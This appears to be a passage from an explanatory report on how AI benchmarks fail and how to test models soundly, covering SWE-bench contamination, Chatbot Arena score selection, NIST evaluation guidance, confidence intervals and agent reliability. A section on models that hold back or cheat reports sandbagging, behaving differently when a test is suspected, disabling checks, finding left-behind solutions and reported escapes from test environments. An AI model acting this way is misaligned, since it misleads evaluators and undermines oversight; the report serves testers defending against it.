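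The 59.4% applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model had trouble with them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If the other tasks were sound and nobody could pass these 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that score.

Some models did appear to have prior information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem report did not explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over as many as 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problem reports or of the human programmers' fixes.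 Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It does not show how many points this added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. Still, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same.

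OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from the company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, had estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, apparently within a day of the original recommendation.

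If models always failed the broken tasks, no score could go much above 70%. The leading models scored higher, so they must have passed some of these tasks, perhaps because certain tests were too lenient or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI did not name a replacement for the test and called on others to build new ones. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. One alternative is to have professionals write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers, as OpenAI does in its GDPval benchmark, but this costs far more than scoring answers with a program.

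### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also raise its score by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a fixed strength and that its chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. A model that leads another by d points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, or about 64% if it leads by 100.

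The study covers two million of these contests and 243 models, up to April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the study's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor that has its own models on the site.

The practice raises scores because each score is estimated from a limited number of votes and is partly due to chance, so the highest of several is usually too high. If all the variants are equally good and their scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, the highest of two will be 0.56σ too high on average, the highest of ten 1.54σ and the highest of 27 about 2σ.

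To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 10, and a company could expect to gain about 20 points by luck from submitting 27 identical copies and keeping the best score.

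The practice is harder to judge with real variants because they differ from one another. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be genuine, in which case releasing the better version is ordinary product development, although "better" here means winning more votes on one website. In another experiment, the team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

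The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports conflicting results. Ten variants add about 100 points in one passage, while 20 variants add about 50 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, reports negligible differences among 50 simulated identical submissions and puts the effect at a tenth of the study's figure. It also objects that the original simulation's result depends entirely on how much spread Singh and colleagues assumed. This criticism is fair, because the spread (σ) would have to be about 65 for ten equally good variants to add 100 points, far more than the experiment with identical copies suggests.

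The site's operator, LMArena, first replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed by this because a company can still release whichever variant scored highest. LMArena argued in a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to state openly that every developer may test several variants. It also said that if more than ten had been tested in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes.

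Fresh votes reduce the bias because nobody selected the model for its luck in them. But if the site pools them with an equal number of older votes, half of the bias remains. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including publishing every score permanently and limiting variants to, for example, three at a time.

The same thing can happen without a leaderboard, for example if a supplier tries 20 prompts on an employer's sample CVs and reports only the best result. The remedy, as with any prompt tuning, is to test the chosen prompt on new CVs.

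### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful. Developers can run them cheaply and often while building a model, and outsiders can repeat a public test to check a result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, mentions the savings in cost and time, although it is mostly a catalogue of faults. The researchers sorted about 110 critical studies into nine kinds of problem. Because they searched specifically for papers that criticise benchmarks, their review is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

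Benchmarks can also be defended on statistical grounds. Each has its own faults, but some of these should cancel out when many benchmarks are combined, as long as the scores have something in common. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that they did for 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between the models' rankings on two sets was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

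Researchers often describe such data with the equation x = Lf + e, where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a smaller number of underlying capabilities, L measures how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e is error. A combined capability index reduces f to a single number. Kearns describes earlier work in which Ruan and colleagues summarised the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks in a similar way. The first component captured about 80% of the variation, and the summary predicted results on other, harder tasks better than the models' size or training computation did. These results support using combined indices to track progress.

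Kearns concludes that the shared general factor is an illusion rather than a capability. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a "general ability" may largely be a measure of size. In the usual analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the scores share. In Kearns's own model, which takes size into account, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the new model adds size and also assumes that scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. When Kearns fitted a version with the curve but without size, the factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Using the curve, rather than adding size, therefore seems to have split the general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the average correlation fell only to 0.48, so the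 tests still had a good deal in common.

Kearns also tested the new model by predicting the top fifth of scores on a set of puzzles that the model had not seen. Its average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one set of puzzles accounts for about 70% of it. Both methods did much better than size alone, which also supports combining scores.

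### From a general ranking to a specific use

The correlations that support a general index also make it harder to say what any one benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the ability each was designed to test. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as with those on other reasoning benchmarks. The scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks gave similar rankings than the intended ability was. They did not control for general ability, which may explain much of the overlap, but the pattern held for both older and newer models.

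One of their examples is BBQ, which is often the only bias test whose results commercial developers publish with a new model. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons carelessly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. An employer that relied on this score to show that a CV-screening model treats men and women alike would have much weaker evidence than it thought.

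An average can also hide what a user needs to know. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones that look suspicious. If an index averaged the two scores, a model that refused everything could score the same as one that refused nothing, although a school using them would notice the difference immediately.

If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two tasks is 0.64, an employer who picks the better of two models on one task will also have picked the better one for the other task about 73% of the time. For the least related pair in Kearns's data, questions about sport and puzzles about who is lying, the correlation was 0.11 and the figure is about 54%. Most buyers probably face worse odds than the average correlation suggests, because Kearns's data include small, weak models as well as large ones, while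 a buyer usually compares a few leading models that are close together on any general measure.

A ranking has no pass mark either. The top model may make too many mistakes for an exam board to accept, and the fifth may be good enough at a tenth of the price. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is doing the job its users have in mind. Eriksson and colleagues describe an older image-recognition system that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy by recognising the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. It would have been little help with patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

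Some uses have no relevant score to combine. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 study that compared what clinicians wanted from AI with the medical benchmarks then available. No benchmark covered the tasks that clinicians asked for most urgently.

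## Official guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests

An employer or agency that finds no published score for its task has to run a test itself or pay someone else to. In the United States, the main official advice on doing so comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency with no power to regulate AI. On 30 January 2026, it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that describes nine practices for automated benchmark tests, in which software scores the answers. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST names technical staff as the draft's main audience but adds that better tests can help anyone who relies on the reports, including people who buy AI systems.

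The draft is voluntary. NIST took comments until 31 March and does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still linking to the January draft in July, when it completed its own guidance. This was the Network's first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2 and offers specific advice on elicitation, automatic grading and debugging. But, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) points out, it does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, so an agency with no suitable benchmark will need other help with both.

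### Setting an objective and choosing a benchmark

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, explains that NIST's first practice is for testers to record how they will use the results and what ability they want to measure. For example, a benefits office considering a model to check applications for missing documents would record that it will use the results to decide whether to start a pilot, and that it wants to measure the model's ability to spot which required documents a file lacks.

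The intended use affects which result matters most. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, urges NIST to give reliability more weight and quotes the draft's statement that high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The office may care less about average accuracy than about how often the model passes an incomplete file, because the claimant could then wait weeks for a payment that never comes.

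Testers then choose a benchmark and record whether it measures the ability directly or only stands in for it. The benefits office could measure the ability directly with a set of its own files with known gaps, whereas a public reading comprehension test would be a stand-in. The International Network advises testers to read individual questions, check that the difficulty suits the models they are comparing, and calculate in advance how many questions the comparison needs.

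Automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to Smith's summary of the draft. Checking for missing documents fits that description, but judging whether a claimant's explanation is believable does not. A benchmark that tests the model alone also cannot show whether caseworkers make better decisions with the model's help. The International Network warns that testers who decide to automate scoring tend to drift towards testing abilities that a machine can score. The office might then test whether the model can find a document labelled "proof of address", when it needs to know whether the model can tell if the document proves the address.

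### Running the test

NIST bases the test procedure on comparability between models, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt keeps the test conditions equal, but the prompt may suit one model better than another. The International Network says testers should mark every model's answers by the same rules but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know what each one can do.

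The Network recommends dividing the questions into three sets so that this adaptation doesn't inflate the score. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. They should also log every setting they tried, including the ones they dropped.

On a small test, these proportions leave few files for the final score, which makes it less precise. If the benefits office has 200 files, the final score would be based on only 40 to 60 of them, and a result of 80% would have a margin of error of 10 to 12 points either way. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. The office might do better to tune on 50 files and calculate the final score on the other 150, which would reduce the margin to about 6.4 points.

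For tests that let a model use tools over many steps, the draft also covers limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for when the model should stop, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). These limits are part of the configured system, so results from a test that allows an hour per case are weak evidence of how a service that allows a minute will perform.

When no program can check an answer, testers often have another language model mark it. The International Network wants testers to compare the grading model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small set of human marks to correct a large set of machine marks.

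Suppose a model grader passes 85% of 2,000 answers. It also passes 170 of a further 200 answers, which people mark too. The people reject 16 of those 170 and pass four that the grader failed, so they pass 158, or 79%. The grader's pass rate was 6 points too high, and the corrected rate for the 2,000 answers is 85 − 6 = 79%. The margin of error is about 4.6 points, compared with 5.6 points using the 200 human marks alone. However, this corrects only the average. If the grader passes too many long answers and fails too many short ones, people who wrote short answers will still get the wrong marks.

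The Network recommends small trial runs to catch mistakes before the full run, and then reading transcripts, especially of failed attempts. A low score may mean that the model misread an instruction, answered in the wrong format or refused the task. If the model scores far below published results on the trial questions, its host may be serving a degraded version, such as one compressed to save computing power. Testers can use software to search thousands of transcripts for such problems, but they also need to check the software against human judgement.

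### What a report should disclose

NIST's last three practices cover statistical analysis, sharing the details and making qualified claims. Together with the Network's advice on record-keeping, they imply that a report should give:

- the purpose of the test, the ability it measures and what it leaves out
- the benchmark's version, the number of questions and which ones the testers used for tuning
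- the model's version and host, the prompts, tools and internet access, the reasoning effort and randomness settings, and whether safeguards were on
- the number of tries per question and how the testers combined them, such as an average or pass@k
- the scoring rules and, for a model grader, how well its marks agreed with people's
- the margin of uncertainty and any source of variation that it ignores, such as the format of the prompt
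- refusals, suspected cheating and signs that the model recognised the test

Others need most of these details to reproduce a result, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires model evaluations to be reproducible. NIST also suggests that testers consider publishing results for each question, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. However, published transcripts can reveal the questions and so lead to contamination. A benefits office could not publish claimants' files, but it could let an outside auditor read them.

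The benefits office might make the qualified claim that a named version of a model, with a given prompt and no web access, found every missing document in 80% of 200 files from March, give or take 5.5 points. The test would not support the broader claim that "the model is 80% accurate at checking applications", because the files that arrive in September may be different.

### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

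The office may want to know how well the model did on the 200 March files, or how well it would do on all files like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider class of questions that the set represents.

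Suppose model A answers 200 questions once each and gets 160 right. Its score is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.5 points, from 74.5% to 85.5%. If testers drew a new set of 200 questions many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the wider class of questions.

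Model B scores 84% on a different set of 200 questions, with a margin of about 5.1 points. The margin for the difference between the models is √(5.5² + 5.1²), or about 7.5 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from 3.5 points in A's favour to 11.5 points in B's, so the results do not show which model is better. Each model would have to answer about 700 questions for a four-point difference to be statistically significant.

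Testing both models on the same 200 questions can help a great deal, because neither gets an easier set. If B is right on ten questions that A gets wrong, and A is right on two that B gets wrong, B leads by four points with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If the counts are 28 and 20 instead, the lead is the same but the margin of error is about 6.8 points. Buyers have good reason to ask for results on each question, because they cannot distinguish these cases from the two averages alone.

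Testers might hope to narrow the interval by asking the same 200 questions again and again. This removes the luck in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the testers happened to pick. If a model answers n questions k times each, the variance of its average score is

(B + W/k)/n

where B measures how much its chance of success varies from one question to another, and W measures how much its answers vary on the same question. Only W shrinks as k grows.

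For example, say the model always gets 140 of the questions right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 80%, B is 0.11 and W is 0.05. The margins are then as follows.

| Answers collected | Margin for the questions on the test | Margin for the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one try each | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 200 questions, ten tries each | ±1.0 points | ±4.7 points |
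| 200 questions, unlimited tries | 0 | ±4.6 points |
| 2,000 similar questions, one try each | ±1.0 points | ±1.8 points |

Trying 200 questions ten times each takes about as much computing as trying 2,000 questions once, but the tester learns much less about how the model does on the wider class of questions. New questions may still cost more overall, since someone has to write them and check the answers.

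The table also explains a result in NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the study. The usual formula for the standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but makes them too wide for benchmark accuracy. In the example, the formula gives ±5.5 points, but the correct margin for the 200 questions themselves is ±3.1.

Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether a software update changed a model's results on one fixed exam paper. A benefits office needs generalized accuracy, because it will use the model on new files. The interval around that estimate still does not account for poor external validity, for example if all 200 test files were typed but many real applications are handwritten.

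### The mixed model and what it showed

Keller and colleagues also recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that the chance p of a correct answer follows

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The equation is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, the abilities, with random ones, the difficulties, which usually follow a bell curve. If an AI model's ability is 2 and the average difficulty is 0, the model has an 88% chance of answering an average question correctly, 50% for a question with a difficulty of 2 and 98% for one with a difficulty of −2. The tester averages these chances over the whole bell curve to find the model's generalized accuracy. If the standard deviation of the difficulties is 2, the generalized accuracy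 is about 78%, below the 88% for an average question, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

The study applied this method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of reasoning puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. On GPQA Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same accuracy figures as simple averages, but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of questions.

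Chemistry questions had the highest estimated difficulty for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an exam board cannot assume that the scripts its examiners find difficult will also be difficult for a marking model.

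The method can also show where models fail. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their success varied more between questions, so a tester could look for the kinds of table that cause trouble. On the logic puzzles, more of the variation came from a model answering the same question differently on different tries, so taking the most common of several answers might help.

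Narrower intervals require stronger assumptions. If a benchmark contains a cluster of broken questions that nobody can answer properly, the question difficulties will not follow a bell curve and the interval may be wrong. Plotting the estimated difficulties can reveal such a cluster.

Related methods can reduce the number of repeats. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (November 2026) estimates how a single system's chance of success varies across tasks. With five tries per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80. It also estimates how much a prompt's wording matters by treating each wording as a separate question. A tester who wants to know about the wider class of tasks still needs enough questions.

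### Models that hold back or cheat

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a model's score, but not for a model performing below its ability or getting the right result without doing the task.

Testers will find it hard to tell from a model's score that it is holding back. Suppose a model did careless work, without saying so, whenever a prompt mentioned job cuts. Repeating the test would not expose this, because the model would score low each time, and the testers might conclude that it lacked the ability.

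OpenAI's finding covers one model on one kind of work, and it does not show that models hold back when they mark essays or check forms. OpenAI found the problem by comparing matched tasks under two descriptions, and other testers can do the same. Repeating the safety tasks more times would not have exposed it, because the model would have kept scoring low. If a model does much worse when a prompt mentions job cuts or benefit refusals, its low score may not reflect what it can do.

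A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network advises testers to report whenever a model's output mentions being tested, and warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Realistic material reduces the risk, because a file with an obviously invented name and no spelling mistakes looks like a test question.

Cheating raises a model's score. The Network's examples include searching for a benchmark's answers online, switching off a check that the model's work would fail, and finding a solution that the testers left in the same folder. Even a little cheating matters when scores are close. On a 200-question test, cheating successfully on 4% of the questions gives a model eight correct answers, which is the difference between scoring 80% and 84%.

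Testers can switch off internet access, isolate the test from other systems and search the transcripts for shortcuts, but these precautions may not always be enough. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Switching off the internet also makes a test less realistic if the model will have web access when it is used. An employer planning to use a model with web access could test it both with and without the web, then read the transcripts for questions it got right only with web access.

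### Civil-rights objections and the case for a narrow document

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations welcomed the draft but objected that it says too little about discrimination. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance used the guidance to test several language models that recommended homes to buyers. The alliance looked for racial bias and for steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. If the objective does not mention discrimination, a team can follow the rest of the guidance carefully and still miss it.

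The coalition wants testers in high-stakes fields to look for disparate treatment and disparate impact. A housing model shows disparate treatment if it recommends different areas to two buyers who differ only in race. It has a disparate impact if an apparently neutral rule, such as favouring buyers with long credit histories, leaves one group with worse outcomes. In its letter, the coalition also asks for separate test results for each legally protected group, human oversight, monitoring after release and new benchmarks for fields such as education and employment.

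The alliance's own test partly supports its request for methods other than automated scoring. People who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. But the letter gives no figures, so it does not show how common these failures were. The alliance also found that using another company's model as a grader is risky, because the company may withdraw it and leave the tester unable to repeat the test.

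Reliable results for each group would require much larger tests. If a 200-case test covers two groups equally and the model is about 80% accurate for both, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 11 points, so the test could easily miss a gap of eight points. With four groups of 50, the margin for each pair would be about 16 points. A report could therefore break down results by group and still provide little evidence that the model is equally accurate for all of them.

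The document's narrow scope is defensible. NIST presents automated benchmarks as one tool among several, useful when time, expertise or money is short, and expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of test. A short document about one tool can give testers specific instructions. Legislatures and courts, not a measurement agency, have the authority to decide how large a difference between groups is unlawful.

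Industry groups also prefer flexibility. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed a related NIST plan in its *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025) because the plan would help organisations design tests for their own systems without prescribing methods. NIST's outline of the plan gives a practical reason for this approach, which is that some methods cannot test certain qualities and other tests are possible in theory but unworkable in practice.

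These are good arguments against prescribing one method for everybody, but weaker arguments against telling testers to consider discrimination when they set the objective, since that leaves the method open. A voluntary document can also contain firm requirements. In a July 2026 draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that "shall" describes only what an organisation must do to claim that it conforms. AI 800-2 could work the same way. Nobody would have to follow it, but an employer that claimed to follow it for a hiring model would have to test for differences between groups.

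The Box Commons, a group that promotes standards for AI agents, criticized the draft for treating a test as a single event and not explaining how often to repeat it, what should trigger a new test or how to use the results for certification. A school that tests a tutoring model in August may be using a different version by January.

NIST has addressed some of these requests elsewhere. AI 800-4 compiles practitioners' findings on monitoring systems after release, and NIST also describes an agreement to support AI testing when federal agencies buy systems. The ARIA 0.1 pilot (NIST, 2025) combined model testing with field testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The coalition had asked for this kind of combination, but the instructions in AI 800-2 do not include it.

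### Blind data and custom-built tests

Two newer NIST projects address problems that advice on running public benchmarks cannot solve. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched on 27 July 2026, tests models on data that their developers have never seen. This protects the score from contamination, and developers no longer score their own models. Developers submit models voluntarily. Researchers and other experts can contribute original data and tasks, and NIST will run leading models on them and share the comparison.

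AITE will be of little direct use to schools and employers at first. According to PYMNTS, it starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and accepts only a limited number of outside models and tasks. NIST plans to add language tasks later, and an exam board might then be able to contribute marked scripts that have never been public. The agency warns against assuming that early results predict performance in all real uses, and says that publishing a result is not government approval. A blind test also evaluates the model as submitted, while a school would use it with its own prompts and staff.

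On 24 November NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST's AI centre now also uses in its own name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). An uplift study compares people who use an AI system with people who rely on existing methods, such as an internet search. Such a study can show whether caseworkers do better with a model than without it.

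NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is the most relevant document for an organisation that has to build its own test. It is a draft that was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

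The benefits office could first state that it wants faster decisions without more wrongful refusals. It would then choose what to measure, such as missed documents, processing time and how often caseworkers overrule the model, and design "Events" that produce the data. One Event might be a benchmark of 200 files and another a month-long trial with caseworkers. The office would then combine the results and check whether they answer its original question. A fast, accurate model might still fail if caseworkers stopped reading the files themselves.

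This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Two agencies could test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, and a supplier could design an assessment that its own product is likely to pass. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a passing score can create misplaced confidence, and advises organisations to ask whether the test was designed to measure what they need to know about the system in its intended use.

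## Testing for reliability and for acceptable work

A benefits office that runs a model once on 200 files learns only how often the model was right in that run. Running the model repeatedly on the same files can show whether each file would get the same answer again. To find out whether caseworkers could send the model's letters to claimants without rewriting them, the office needs reviewers who know the work and are willing to reject letters that aren't good enough.

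### Random errors and fixed errors

The gap between pass@k (at least one success in k tries) and pass^k (success in all k) depends on whether the model's errors are random or always fall on the same questions. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and a tester gives it every question eight times. If its errors are random, it gets all eight tries right on about 78% of the questions (0.97⁸) and at least one right on practically all of them. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, both figures are 97%. A test with one try per question gives about 97% in either case, so it cannot show which kind of error the model makes.

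For decisions about individual people, a fixed pattern of errors is worse than a random one until someone knows which cases trigger it. Suppose a school uses a model to mark short answers right or wrong. If the errors are random, marking each answer three times and taking the majority verdict cuts the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%. If they are fixed, the extra marking doesn't reduce the error rate, and a pupil who appeals gets the same wrong mark again. Once examiners know that the model fails on, say, answers with diagrams, they can mark those themselves, and the fixed errors become easier to manage than random ones.

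Random errors are a bigger risk than fixed ones for an employer that has a model do the same job every week, such as reconciling a payroll file. A fixed error shows up in the first week and someone corrects it. With random errors, the chance of eight correct weeks in a row is only 78%, and nobody can tell in advance which weeks will have errors.

Repeated runs that agree can still be wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models answered problems from a graduate economics exam in five waves. When the models gave no explanation, adding a red herring to a problem lowered their accuracy from 55% to 44%. Their consistency barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same answer in all five waves, so a school that checked only whether the runs agreed would have missed the drop in accuracy.

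### Twelve measures from Princeton

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors have long treated reliability as several distinct properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies that approach to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It uses twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
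|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions | Ran each task five times and compared the outcomes, the types of action, their order and the resources used |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Divided accuracy under each change by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence is a guide to its success | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task and compared the rating with the result |
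| Safety | How often it breaks rules and how much harm results | Had a language model search the transcripts for violations and grade their severity |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. As an example of poor consistency, the team describes an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice.

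Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 60% of the tasks for which it reports 60% confidence. An agent that reports 60% on every task can be well calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence rating to a task it solved than to a task it failed. An office that wants caseworkers to read only the doubtful files needs good discrimination above all.

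Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score. They keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still have a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all since superseded. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Wrong answer keys especially distort measures of predictability, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

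Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better, and the newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not improve on GAIA and fell in some recent models. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Similarly, in applicant screening, the order of the candidates can change a model's choice. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

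Part of the gap may come from how consistency is calculated. If an agent that never solved a task starts to solve it in three runs out of five, its accuracy on that task rises from 0 to 60% while its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Models that solve hard tasks only some of the time will therefore look inconsistent. This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the team attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a task. It does not explain why models had trouble with reworded instructions. The evidence is also thin for a claim about the whole industry, because the team used only two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and tried only one set of supporting software on each.

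Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right needs no separate reliability test, because it is also perfectly reliable, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can need very different precautions. They also think that how reliable an agent must be should depend on who sees its output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

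The same group used an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, in its advice to NIST. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* ends with six requests. The group asks NIST to list reliability among the standard objectives of a test, and to explain how to tell whether a benchmark allows repeated runs and varied conditions. It also asks NIST to make reliability one of the principles for designing the test procedure, with instructions on repeating tasks, rewording prompts and recording a model's confidence. It wants the analysis to separate failures that recur on the same tasks from failures that occur on different tasks each time, and to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. The last two requests are that NIST treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging safety, and that it warn readers not to mistake accuracy for reliability.

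The requests are sensible for high-stakes uses, but meeting them costs money. Each task needs at least twelve runs, made up of five ordinary runs, five with the task reworded, one with injected faults and one with changed formats. For the benefits office's 200 files, that is at least 2,400 runs. Repeats can't replace new files, but the office can use them to find out which of the two patterns of error its model has. It might save money by running all 200 files once and repeating a random 50 of them.

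### Questions that almost anyone can answer

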